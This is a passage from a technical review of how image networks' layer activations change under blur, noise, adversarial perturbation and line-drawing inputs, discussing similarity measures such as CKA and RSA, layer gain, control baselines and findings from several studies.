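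Other random networks can push inputs apart. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied layers that use the S-shaped tanh function instead of ReLU. Any two inputs converged through the layers when the random weights were small, but when the weights were large, even nearby inputs separated until they were almost orthogonal. The correlation between two inputs typically took about 20 layers to settle, while the length of their vectors settled within about four. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that the gap between the correlation and its final value shrinks roughly as $e^{-l/\xi}$ after $l$ layers, where $\xi$ depends on the variances of the weights and biases. At the boundary between converging and separating, $\xi$ becomes infinite.

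This drift affects the raw cosine much more than RSA. Since $f$ increases with $c$, a random ReLU layer preserves the order of distances between inputs of equal length. If image A is closer to B than to C before the layer, it still is afterwards. An RSA score based on rank correlation therefore doesn't rise just because the network is deep. Centring also helps, because it removes the large component that all the images come to share.

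Training changes the weights, so $f$ can't predict the curve of a trained classifier, which has to keep different classes apart. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* describes results from 14 trained convolutional networks whose object representations became less consistent across image transformations at higher layers. A declining curve may therefore be normal for a trained network, and its baselines have to be measured on that network.

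### Inherited change and new change

A late layer can differ greatly between the clean and distorted runs because an earlier layer passed on a large difference. To separate inherited change from new change, let $r_l$ be the relative Euclidean distance between the two activation vectors at layer $l$. The layer's gain is

$$g_l = \frac{r_l}{r_{l-1}}$$

For the first layer, $r_0$ is the relative change in the pixels. An invented series shows why gain matters:

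| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Gain | – | 1.2 | 1.33 | 5 | 1.2 |

The change is largest at layer 5, but that layer multiplies the incoming change by only 1.2, the same as layer 2. Layer 4 has the largest multiplier. Subtracting neighbouring values would make layer 5 look worse than layer 2, because layer 5 adds 0.08 and layer 2 adds only 0.01.

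A layer that raises the relative change from 0.002 to 0.05, a gain of 25, lowers the cosine similarity by only about 0.001 if the vectors have equal length. In a random ReLU network, very small changes have an average gain close to 1 because the slope of $f$ at $c = 1$ is exactly 1. Larger changes shrink slightly, with a gain of about 0.95 for inputs with a cosine of 0.9 and 0.83 for orthogonal inputs.

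Gain also has an upper limit. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the standard bound for the absolute change in a ReLU layer. Writing $\delta_l$ for the distorted activations minus the clean ones,

$$\|\delta_l\| \le \sigma_{\max}(W_l)\,\|\delta_{l-1}\|$$

where $\sigma_{\max}(W_l)$, the spectral norm, is the most by which the layer's weights can stretch any vector. The added constants cancel in the subtraction, and a ReLU never moves two values further apart. The paper treats a spectral norm above 1 as a sign that the layer amplifies the change, but the inequality only permits amplification. Whether it happens depends on the direction of the change.

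Suppose a layer multiplies unit 1 by 3 and unit 2 by 0.5, and the clean activations are (1, 1). Adding 0.1 to unit 1 gives a relative gain of 1.4, while adding the same amount to unit 2 gives 0.23. A high gain at layer 4 may therefore mean that layer 3 has turned the change towards a direction that layer 4 amplifies.

A low gain late in the network doesn't show that the late layers are working correctly either. ReLU activations are never negative, so two activation vectors of equal length can't have a cosine below 0 or a relative distance above 1.41. Once the distorted image's activations are as far from the clean image's as an unrelated image's would be, the distance has little room to grow. Gains also become unstable when $r_{l-1}$ is close to zero. Averaging their logarithms over images keeps a few huge ratios from dominating the result.

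### Error amplification

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of relative change through a large classifier in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They trained a denoising network to restore the pixels of attacked ImageNet pictures before passing them to Inception v3, a convolutional classifier. On the stronger attacks aimed at the classifier, the denoiser cut the average pixel difference from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was still only 13.8%, compared with 14.4% without the denoiser and 76.7% on clean images.

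To find out why, the researchers measured the relative change at each layer for 30 images, using sums of absolute differences instead of Euclidean distance. The small perturbation left after denoising grew through the layers, an effect they called error amplification. At the top of the network, it was close to the change caused by the original attack and much larger than the change caused by Gaussian noise, their baseline. A second denoiser, trained to restore the classifier's output scores instead of the pixels, raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though its images were further from the clean images than the attacked ones were. The size of a distortion in the pixels is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on late layers.

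In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured growth at each step between layers more directly. They divided the squared change by the number of units and took the ratio between consecutive layers. For each step, they used harmless image transformations to set an upper bound on normal growth. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, at least one step exceeded its bound for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly transformed ones. The 3.6% is low partly because they used harmless transformations to set the bounds. In attacked images, the largest single step accounted for an average of 70% of the total growth.

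The 70% share should be interpreted with care because Yun and colleagues add up the ratios, while growth through successive layers multiplies. In the invented series above, layer 4 accounts for 84% of the sum of squared gains but 71% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Yun and colleagues also don't divide by the length of the clean activations, so a layer that only triples every activation gets a squared gain of nine. The bounds correct for this scaling because they come from the same step, but the 70% share doesn't use them.

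Liao and colleagues describe gradual growth, while Yun and colleagues describe a few large jumps. Both could be right, because the average curve would rise smoothly if each image had one large jump but the layer varied between images. Plotting the gains of individual images would show whether this is happening.

### Controls and the noise floor

Each control keeps part of the original comparison and removes another part, so that a researcher can rule out one explanation for the score.

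| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| An untrained network of the same design | Architecture and depth alone produce the curve |
| Another image of the same class | The score reflects the class and not the individual picture |
| An image of another class | Any two images would score as high |
| Two halves of the clean set, paired at random | The number of images or the way of estimating the score makes it high |
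| A distortion of equal size that causes no error | Any change of this size would lower the score as much |
| Correction for pixel similarity | The layer only passes on similarity already present in the pixels |

The untrained network should receive the same clean and distorted pairs as the trained one, and the test should be repeated with several sets of random weights to show how much the result varies. Researchers have applied this control to an untrained VGG-16 with photographs and line drawings. Architecture can contribute more to similarity than the learned weights do, as Truzzi and Cusack (2020) found in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain* when they compared two versions of the classifier AlexNet with activity in a visual area of the brain.

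Images of another class give a noise floor, the score for inputs that have no relevant relation. If the clean and distorted pair scores $s$ and the floor is $s_0$, a simple adjustment is

$$s' = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

which is 1 for identical activations and 0 at the floor. The adjustment can reverse the direction of a curve, as these invented values show:

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
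|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and distorted pair | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Unrelated images | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Adjusted score | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The distorted copy's raw score rises with depth, but the gap between it and an unrelated picture's score, the floor, steadily shrinks. If the floor is very close to 1, small errors in either score change the result a lot, so it is safer to report both raw scores too.

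Clean images of the same class help to interpret a drop in similarity in the late layers. Suppose two clean cat pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.8 in a late layer, and a blurred cat picture has the same similarity to its own clean version. The layer may have lost what distinguishes this cat from others but kept what marks it as a cat, which is all the classifier needs. If the blurred picture's similarity is 0.5 instead, its activations have moved further than ordinary variation between cats would explain.

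The split-half control is most useful for CKA and RSA. The researcher randomly divides the clean images into two halves, pairs each image in one half with an arbitrary image from the other, and computes the score. The paired images are different, so any similarity comes from the estimator and from properties that both halves share. The clean-versus-distorted comparison should use the same number of images as one half, since uncorrected CKA depends on sample size. Pairing images within classes gives a higher baseline score because it includes the similarity due to class.

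Another quick check is to run the same clean image through the network twice. A frozen network should give identical activations both times. If it doesn't, dropout, a training method that switches off random units, may still be on. Schoenholz and colleagues showed that in random networks, dropout makes the activations for even identical inputs drift apart with depth.

### Changes that cause no error

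A harmless distortion should change the pixels by the same relative amount as the harmful one, since a weaker distortion would give a higher similarity curve even if no layer were at fault. One can also keep the distortion fixed and compare the images the network then misclassifies with those it still gets right. The network should be about equally confident on the clean versions of both groups, because otherwise the failures may be images that were already close to the border between two classes.

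*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) compared three language models on original and altered questions with the same meaning, and recorded the first layer at which the two runs diverged. In Mistral-7B this was layer 9.1 on average when the answer changed and 11.6 when it didn't. The averages were 13.0 and 14.7 in Llama-3-8B, and 17.2 and 19.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. The runs therefore diverged even when the answer stayed the same, about two layers later than when it changed. We can learn little from the point of divergence in a failed case until we compare it with those in successful cases.

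*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with typing errors and other small corruptions. In the model Phi-3.5, the size of the change in activations barely distinguished failures from successes through layer 14 for most types of corruption. The difference between the two groups was greatest at layers 28 to 32, where it was usually about half a standard deviation, so they still overlapped heavily. But the change was largest in the early layers and had shrunk by 34% to 60% by the final layer.

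Curves from different networks are even harder to compare. In a test with other kinds of typing errors, Llama-3-8B had a final-layer cosine distance of 0.066 to 0.105, about five times that of Phi-3.5. Yet Llama still correctly answered 87% to 90% of the questions it had originally got right, compared with 60% to 72% for Phi. These are text models, so the numbers don't apply to image classifiers, but the same comparison is easy to make with images.

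### Similarity already present in the pixels

Two photographs with similar pixels usually produce similar activations in the first layers of almost any network, and this can make CKA and RSA high for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the first layers of pairs of ResNets on 20 small photographs. Two networks with heavily randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99. A network trained on ImageNet and a copy fine-tuned on the small photographs had a CKA of 0.95, although one would expect them to share more features than the randomised pair. The sampling error of uncorrected CKA with so few images probably also contributed to these high scores.

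Their correction, called deconfounding, uses the table of similarities between images. Let $K$ be this table for a layer's activations and $K^0$ the same table for the pixels. Regression finds the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits $K$, and the researcher subtracts it:

$$dK = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K^0_{ij} K_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} (K^0_{ij})^2}$$

They do this for both networks and compare what remains. For CKA, they must also remove any negative eigenvalues the subtraction creates. After the correction, the randomised pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

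Cui and colleagues then used 50 randomised ResNets to build a distribution of scores expected by chance, and checked whether pairs of trained networks scored above its 95% range. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, every trained pair did so on corrected CKA. On ordinary CKA, none did when the researchers had randomised the comparison networks by adding noise to their weights, and 28% did when they had shuffled the weights. In the last two blocks, no pair scored above the range on either version. The correction also made little difference to how well similarity on clean images predicted differences in accuracy on corrupted ones, raising the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

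The method assumes that pixel similarity contributes a multiple of $K^0$ to each layer, which becomes less plausible with depth. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead. This is similar to measuring gain, because it measures the similarity that the current layer adds. It improved detection in the deep blocks, but it discards what the layer carries over from all earlier ones, including information that the class decision may depend on.

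These experiments gave both networks the same images. A comparison of clean and distorted images has two pixel tables, so the natural extension is to correct each set of activations with its own table. The uncorrected score is still worth reporting because it measures how similar the next layer's inputs are. But when a distortion barely changes the pixels, early activations are similar because the images are, so their similarity isn't evidence that the network has learned features that withstand the distortion.

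## What do blur and noise change at each layer?

Two studies from 2016 examined how blur affects the layers of VGG-16. Both found large changes in the late layers, but their findings differed on the early ones. More recent studies test stronger networks on many more images, though most of their results concern only the end of the network.

### Two early studies of VGG-16

Dodge and Karam tested four ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 images and found all four sensitive to blur and noise, but fairly resilient to JPEG compression and reduced contrast. When the noise had a standard deviation of 90, average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still easily recognise the pictures. To find out why, the researchers compared by eye the filter outputs from the first and last convolutional layers of VGG-16 for the Persian cat photograph. Blur changed the outputs slightly in the first layer and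 greatly in the last. Noise activated many filters in the first layer. In the last layer the outputs looked less noisy, but they were still very different from the clean ones.

A simple filter shows why noise is so visible in the first layer. Suppose the filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and applies a ReLU. It outputs 0 everywhere in a flat patch of sky. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each pixel gives the differences a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{2}$, or about 28, so the filter now responds at about half of the positions.

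Blur changes the image only where the brightness varies, so the flat patch stays the same. If the brightness jumps by 100 at a sharp edge, the filter outputs 100 at one position and 0 on either side. After a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the peak output is about 20, and the filter also gives weak outputs at several neighbouring positions. Blur has much less effect on the output of a filter that averages brightness or colour.

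Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, measured how blur changes the activations of VGG-16. They simulated an out-of-focus lens by spreading each pixel over a disk with a radius of 8 pixels. At each position in the network's five pooling layers, they recorded whether each channel was positive or zero. They then computed the Hamming distance, which here is the share of channels whose state differed between the sharp and blurred images. The activations differed at all five layers, including the first.

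### How both results could be right

The two blurs were probably similar in strength. A disk of radius 8 spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, and Vasiljevic and colleagues found that the disk and this Gaussian lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. They blurred images with a shorter side of 384 pixels and then shrank them to 256, which reduces the standard deviation to about 2.7. Dodge and Karam used 2 for the cat, which is comparable if their image was about the same size.

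The difference in method matters more, because the on/off score discards the size of each activation. At the blurred edge, the neighbouring positions that went from 0 to a weak response all count as changed, even though the filter's output looks like a softer version of the same edge. The score can also miss a large change. If two channels go from (5, 0.1) to (0.1, 5), both stay on, so the Hamming distance is 0, but the cosine similarity is only 0.04.

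The studies also measured different layers. The first pooling layer comes after two convolutional layers, so the difference could grow through one more layer than in the outputs Dodge and Karam displayed. Each comparison also used only one photograph. Blur changes a picture of fine fur more than a picture of a smooth wall, so we can't tell from either study how much the first layers change on average.

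The Hamming distances are also hard to compare across depths without baselines. If channels are active at random, two unrelated inputs differ in 50% of a layer's channels when half are active for each input, but in only 18% when a tenth are. A low distance in a late layer may therefore partly reflect how few of its channels are active.

### Training on blurred images

Vasiljevic and colleagues then fine-tuned VGG-16 on an equal mix of sharp images and images with four strengths of blur, for three passes through the training set. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable, rose from 60.97% to 87.01% on the strongest blur and hardly changed on sharp images. They also fine-tuned a version on the strongest blur alone.

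| Test images | Original network | Fine-tuned on sharp and blurred images | Fine-tuned on strongest blur only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.88% | 90.59% | 16.10% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.48% | 89.44% | 67.03% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 60.97% | 87.01% | 88.43% |
| Camera shake | 69.02% | 80.78% | 60.52% |
| Horizontal motion, 8 pixels | 83.32% | 80.66% | 28.02% |

Fine-tuning on the mix made the network's sharp and blurred activations similar at the fifth pooling layer and, to a lesser extent, at the fourth. They were still very different in the early layers. This comparison again uses one example image, whereas the accuracies come from the whole ImageNet validation set.

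The fine-tuned network can therefore recognize blurred pictures even though its early activations differ from those for sharp pictures. Each layer in VGG-16 takes input only from the layer before it, so the early layers must pass on enough information to identify most of the blurred pictures.

This doesn't prove that the original early layers passed on enough information, because fine-tuning may have changed their filters. Vasiljevic and colleagues mention concurrent work in which fine-tuning only the first layers of AlexNet recovered some of the lost accuracy. They also left the network unchanged and sharpened the blurred images with a program that was given the exact shape of the blur. On a subset of the images, this raised top-5 accuracy from 61.57% to 87.00%, almost the same as with fine-tuning. The blurred images therefore contained enough information, but because repairing the input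 worked about as well as fine-tuning the network, neither repair identifies a faulty layer. Correcting individual filters under blur and noise is a more direct test.

The version trained only on strong blur had an accuracy of 16.10% on sharp images, although a sharp image contains all the information in its blurred copy. It failed because the sharp images didn't resemble its training images, so lost information doesn't explain every failure. A similarity curve for this network would also show a difference between sharp and blurred activations, but it wouldn't show that the later layers can use the blurred image and not the sharp one.

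Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that the early layers stayed different after fine-tuning because their receptive fields may be too small to judge blur. The relative sizes of the blur and the receptive fields support this. After the images were shrunk for the network, the blur disk was about 11 pixels across, wider than the 6-pixel receptive field at the first pooling layer but far narrower than those at the fourth and fifth. A unit in the first pooling layer can't easily distinguish a blurred edge from a naturally gentle change in brightness. The researchers also suggest that invariance to blur is easier to achieve once the layers represent something closer to the meaning of the picture.

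### A vision transformer on corrupted images

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) studied how images cluster in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They measured the cosine distance between the activations for every pair of 200 test images, 20 from each class, and linked each pair closer than a chosen threshold. A component is a group of images connected by links, directly or through other images. Ideally, there would be ten components, one for each class.

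The researchers applied this to layer 11, the last of the network's twelve layers (numbered from 0). They compared clean images with CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with standard corruptions at five severities. Per-class purity in the table is the share of a class's images in the component that holds the most of them, averaged over the ten classes.

| Images | Accuracy | Components | Per-class purity |
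|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.8% | 33 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 1 | 88.7% | 58 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 5 | 68.3% | 128 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur, severity 1 | 93.8% | 34 | 0.84 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 81.8% | 94 | 0.52 |
| Fog, severity 5 | 75.8% | 94 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression, severity 5 | 80.0% | 89 | 0.56 |

The largest group for a class held about 17 of its 20 images when they were clean and about 7 under the strongest noise. Mild motion blur changed almost nothing. Per-class purity broadly fell with accuracy, but severe fog and severe motion blur had nearly the same purity even though accuracy was six percentage points lower under fog.

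Athreya and Rosen conclude that corruption breaks each class into separate groups instead of mixing the classes. Their evidence is that most images still shared a component mainly with images of their own class. Global purity, which measures this, stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 in every condition. However, a component with one image is always pure, and if 200 images are divided into 128 components, many components must contain only one image.

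The choice of threshold is another problem, because Athreya and Rosen select it with a score that uses the true labels and gives global purity a weight of 0.7. If noise moves the classes closer together, this score will tend to select a lower threshold, which keeps the classes apart by splitting each of them into pieces. When they tracked the clusters across a range of thresholds, the classes merged much earlier under salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, than on clean images. So the rise from 33 to 128 components is good evidence that the noise disturbed the last layer, but it doesn't show whether the classes broke up or moved towards each other.

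The method also can't easily locate the layer where the damage began. On clean images, per-class purity was between 0.05 and 0.07 in layers 0 to 6, and 0.05 is the lowest possible value with 20 images per class. It reached 0.23 at layer 9 and 0.77 at layer 10. Clean images barely cluster by class before layer 10, so noise could completely change the early activations without lowering the score.

### Satellite images

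Lehmann and colleagues compared each clean image with its corrupted copy. They tested eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, all with frozen weights. They trained a linear classifier on top of each network, using clean images. The corruptions were cloud, sensor noise and motion blur, each at five severities.

They recorded CKA and mean cosine similarity at four evenly spaced depths, along with a split-half noise floor. These measurements could be used to plot similarity curves, but the results they report are for the final layer.

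Averaged over the three corruptions, CKA at the final layer fell from 0.93 at severity 1 to 0.71 at severity 5 for the satellite networks, and from 0.83 to 0.40 for the photograph networks. Although the satellite networks' activations changed less, these networks classified corrupted images slightly less accurately than the photograph networks. Across all the networks, including a baseline with random filters, sensor noise of severity 3 reduced mean accuracy from 84% to 15%, while motion blur of the same severity reduced it to 66%.

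The satellite networks were also more overconfident. Lehmann and colleagues counted the images whose activations moved more than the median distance and that the network misclassified with a confidence above 0.9. These made up about 14% of the test images for the satellite networks and 6% for the photograph networks. Across networks, higher CKA went with a larger increase in calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The correlation was positive in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, with a median of 0.39, but it was statistically significant in only six. In experiments by Vasiljevic and colleagues, by contrast, blur made VGG-16 spread its probability over more classes.

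Lehmann and colleagues propose that the satellite networks' activations are rigid, meaning they barely change when the image degrades. Nothing would then lower the classifier's confidence. But a high CKA doesn't show that the activations barely changed, because CKA ignores any shift common to all images. Cloud and sensor noise could plausibly cause such a shift, and a classifier trained on clean activations could then give confident wrong answers.

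CKA also gives little weight to low-variance directions, which may be a particular problem here. The satellite networks' clean activations had an average participation ratio of about 13, compared with 31 for the photograph networks, so fewer directions dominate their CKA scores. The recorded cosine similarities could help test the first of these explanations. Panopticon is an exception to the general pattern, since it had a high mean CKA of 0.79 but was the least overconfident network.

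### Brain scans

*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* used four types of MRI scan from each of 95 patients with brain tumours. The researchers applied seven artefacts at five settings each, which gave 13,300 corrupted scans. They passed these through five frozen networks and compared only the final embedding, the single vector that each network produces for a scan.

Noise changed the embeddings of BrainIAC and BrainFM strongly, and those of 3DINO and NeuroVFM less. Blur lowered CKA gradually, and also most in BrainIAC and BrainFM. For BrainIAC, CKA fell close to zero under artefacts that alter the scan's frequencies, such as ringing near sharp boundaries. 3DINO was the most stable overall.

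The number of directions in which the embeddings varied often stayed nearly constant while CKA fell. The artefacts had rearranged the patients' embeddings relative to one another without reducing the number of dimensions they occupied, so a check on dimensionality alone would have missed many of the changes.

Some of the differences between networks may come from how the study calculates CKA. It uses the uncorrected formula with only 95 patients, which inflates similarity scores most when activations vary in many directions. 3DINO's activations had the highest effective dimensionality, so its lead over the other networks may be somewhat smaller than measured. This bias can't explain BrainIAC's fall towards zero, because it raises scores.

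The study has no accuracy figures for the five networks on corrupted scans. As an outside reference, the researchers ran a separate program that marks tissues and tumours, and measured how much its output changed. Ghosting, which adds faint displaced copies of the head to the scan, changed this program's output most but hardly affected the embeddings of three of the five networks. Spikes in the frequency data strongly changed several networks' embeddings but changed the program's output only moderately. An artefact's effect on one system is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another.

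### Which layers the evidence covers

The two oldest studies provide the most evidence about depth, but each examined only one image. The newer studies used larger samples, though their results under distortion don't cover the earlier layers.

| Study | Networks | Images | Where it compares activations under distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam | VGG-16 | 1 | Filter outputs in the first and last convolutional layers |
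| Vasiljevic and colleagues | VGG-16, before and after fine-tuning | 1 | All channels and positions at five pooling layers |
| Athreya and Rosen | ViT-B/16 | 200 per run | Layer 11, one vector per image |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 15 pretrained networks | 986 to 6,300 per dataset | Reported results for the final layer |
| *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* | Five medical networks | 95 per type of scan | Final embedding only |

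The final embedding can show that a distortion has changed what the classifier receives, but not where in the network this happened, because the similarity between clean and distorted activations can fall early, late or steadily and end at the same value.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Athreya and Rosen also tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and found it much less robust than ViT-B/16, a transformer. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy was 63.0% and ViT-B/16's was 91.5%. With salt-and-pepper noise, ResNet-50's accuracy was 10.0%, no better than guessing, and ViT-B/16's was 62.0%. Noise also damaged ResNet-50's clusters more. But ResNet-50 was less accurate on clean images too, at 89.5% compared with 96.0%, and the two networks had different amounts of fine-tuning data, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference is due to architecture.

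The other two studies suggest that architecture matters less than this comparison implies. Lehmann and colleagues tested seven photograph networks, four convolutional networks and three transformers, and all had a mean CKA between 0.56 and 0.67. Among the medical networks, the most stable, 3DINO, and the least stable, BrainIAC, are both transformers, and the convolutional Neuro-SimCLR fell between them. 3DINO learned from many organs and several kinds of scan, while BrainIAC learned only from brain MRI. This may explain why 3DINO was more stable, but the two networks also differ in size and training method.

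None of these comparisons shows whether the two architectures differ in their early layers. They might, because each patch in a transformer can draw on information from every other patch from the first layer, whereas an early convolutional unit is limited to its small receptive field. If small receptive fields kept the early layers of the fine-tuned VGG-16 sensitive to blur, a transformer trained on the same mix of sharp and blurred images could become invariant to blur at an earlier layer. If invariance instead depends on features closer to the meaning of the picture, it should appear late in the transformer too.

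## Why does a photo-trained network fail on line drawings?

A line drawing removes an object's colour and most of its texture but keeps its contours, and people still recognise the object easily. Networks trained on photographs often fail, even though Fan, Yamins and Turk-Browne (2018), in *Common Object Representations for Visual Production and Recognition*, had argued that such networks represent photos and drawings similarly. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile these findings in *From photos to sketches*, and concluded that the middle layers of VGG-16 represent photos and drawings similarly but the failure arises in the later layers. Their controls support some parts of this conclusion better than others.

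### Forty-two objects in three styles

Singer and colleagues took photos of 42 objects, half manmade and half natural, and had a professional artist make a line drawing and a sketch of each. The line drawings followed the contours in the photos closely, while the sketches left out more detail and distorted some contours and proportions. All the objects appeared on a plain grey square.

VGG-16, trained on ImageNet photographs, correctly labelled 33 of the 42 photos (79%), 6 of the 42 drawings (14%) and 1 of the 42 sketches (2%). The researchers accepted any narrower class, such as a breed of dog for "dog". They also asked 480 people online to name the objects, showing each person only one style. People correctly named 97% of the photos, 96% of the drawings and 90% of the sketches, so even the sketches contain enough information to identify most of the objects.

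### Similarity rises, then falls

The researchers recorded activations at the five pooling layers and the first two fully connected layers. For the RSA at each layer, they measured the distance between each pair of objects as one minus the Pearson correlation of their activations. This gave a table of 861 distances for each style, and they compared the tables using rank correlation.

The photo-to-drawing score rose from the first pooling layer to the fourth, then fell sharply. The photo-to-sketch score followed the same pattern but was lower throughout, and was close to zero by the second fully connected layer. The drawing-to-sketch score also rose up to the fourth pooling layer, but didn't fall significantly afterwards. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* (Singer, Cichy and Hebart, 2023) reports scores at VGG-16's second pooling layer of 0.79 between photos and drawings,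 0.41 between photos and sketches, and 0.45 between drawings and sketches, using 48 objects and Pearson correlation between the tables.

Similar pixels can't explain the high photo-to-drawing score in the middle layers. When Singer and colleagues computed the tables from raw pixels, those for photos had a low correlation with those for drawings and sketches. Only drawings and sketches had noticeably similar tables, as one might expect, since both are black lines on a plain background.

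In an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, the photo-to-drawing score also rose up to the fourth pooling layer. The trained network scored significantly higher at the second and third pooling layers, but not at the first or fourth. At the fourth, where the trained network's score peaked, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). The two networks' photo-to-sketch scores didn't differ significantly at any of these four layers. Much of the early similarity therefore comes from the architecture. Singer and colleagues cite evidence that random convolutions preserve local shape while discarding texture. The plain backgrounds may also have increased the similarity, since a long thin object stays long and thin in every style.

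The late fall, however, depends on training. After the fourth pooling layer, the photo-to-drawing score kept rising in the untrained network but fell in the trained one, and from the fifth pooling layer on it was significantly higher in the untrained network. The researchers used only one set of random weights, but a different set seems unlikely to reverse the direction of the change. A network with no fully connected layers showed a similar but weaker late fall, so those layers can't be the only cause.

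An earlier version of the study, *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* (Singer, Seeliger and Hebart, 2020), reported the same rise and fall but did not include the untrained network. Someone who read only that version could reasonably have concluded that the whole rise came from features learned on photographs.

### Have the drawings collapsed or shifted?

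Singer and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in the late layers. In a collapse, the network would map all drawings to nearly the same activations, and the remaining differences would be noise, so no later layer could tell a drawn dog from a drawn chair. In a shift, the drawings' activations would move away from those of the photos but still differ from one another in meaningful ways, so a suitable readout could use those differences.

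The researchers measured the distances between all 126 images and projected them onto two dimensions. The three styles were evenly mixed in the first two pooling layers. From the third onward, the drawings and sketches began to form a joint cluster that became more distinct with depth, while the photos stayed well separated from one another. This clustering could be an early sign of collapse.

They then trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to tell manmade objects from natural ones. It did better than chance from the third pooling layer onwards for photos, the fourth for drawings and the second for sketches. These layers therefore kept some information about what the drawings and sketches showed. But the test is coarse, and it doesn't show that a layer has enough information to choose among 1,000 classes.

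As a finer test, 742 people looked at sets of three objects in the same style and picked the odd one out. Singer and colleagues turned these choices into a table of perceived similarities and compared it with the network's tables. For drawings, the correlation was significant from the third pooling layer onwards, rose until the fifth and then stayed about level. It was weaker than for photos, but the late layers still preserve some of the relations people see between drawn objects, which is good evidence against a complete collapse.

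The high drawing-to-sketch score in the late layers is weaker evidence. It didn't differ significantly between the trained and untrained networks, so it could just reflect how similar drawings and sketches look.

The drawings may not all shift by the same amount in the same direction. A common shift like that would leave the Euclidean distances between them unchanged, but the distances used here are based on Pearson correlation, which a common shift can change if it adds different amounts to different units. Suppose three images have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that every pair has a correlation of −0.5. Adding (5, 0, 0) to each raises the correlation between the first image and either of the others to 0.98, but raises the correlation between the other two to only 0.93. Part of the late fall could therefore come from a common shift, and part from a real rearrangement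 of the drawings. Repeating the analysis with Euclidean distances would help separate the two.

The problem may begin before the fourth pooling layer, where the RSA score first indicates it. In the projection, drawings start to separate from photos at the third pooling layer, while the RSA score is still rising. RSA can't detect this separation because it uses only distances within each style. The layers after the third pooling layer may therefore already be receiving unfamiliar activations.

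### A classifier that doesn't transfer

The idea of a shared format is hardest to reconcile with another test of the manmade–natural classifiers. When Singer and colleagues trained one on photo activations and tested it on drawings or sketches, it didn't perform significantly better than chance at any layer, including the fourth pooling layer, where the RSA score peaked. A classifier trained on drawings did transfer to sketches.

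This is compatible with the high RSA score. Suppose a layer has one informative unit, with activations of 0 and 1 for two photos of natural objects, and 3 and 4 for two photos of manmade ones. A classifier trained on these photos could put the boundary at 2. If drawings of the same objects raise each activation by 5, the natural objects give 5 and 6 and the manmade ones 8 and 9. The distances between objects don't change, so RSA on Euclidean distances is 1. A classifier trained on the drawings could separate them perfectly with a boundary at 7, but the one trained on photos labels all four drawings manmade and is right half the time.

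Subtracting each style's mean from its real activations would test whether a common shift caused the failure, because it would remove any such shift. If the classifier still failed, the network would probably encode the difference between manmade and natural objects in different directions for photos and drawings.

The photos and drawings of the 42 objects share a representation in the middle layers only in a weak sense. Their arrangement is similar, but a linear readout fitted to the photos doesn't necessarily work on the drawings. The network's own next layer also has weights fitted to photos. It might work better on drawings than the manmade–natural classifier does, because its filters cover small patches and it detects many features at once, but a high RSA score alone can't show this.

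The failed transfer is also weaker evidence than a successful one would have been, because the study used only 42 objects. The researchers trained the classifier on 36 objects and tested it on the other six. They repeated this 1,000 times with different splits, which makes the average more stable but adds no new objects. If the 42 answers were independent, a classifier would need 27 right, or 64%, to beat chance at the 5% level in a single one-sided test. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would reach that threshold only about a third of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 65% about 60% of the time. This calculation differs from the study's own randomisation test, which was corrected for testing many layers, but the sample is clearly too small to rule out weak transfer. The researchers are much less likely to have missed strong transfer, since the same number of objects was enough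 to detect transfer from drawings to sketches.

Singer, Cichy and Hebart found that classifiers trained on people's brain responses to one style did work on the others. This held for all three styles, in both early and higher visual areas, and accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Accuracy was still lower across styles than within one in most comparisons, so the brain's responses also depend partly on style.

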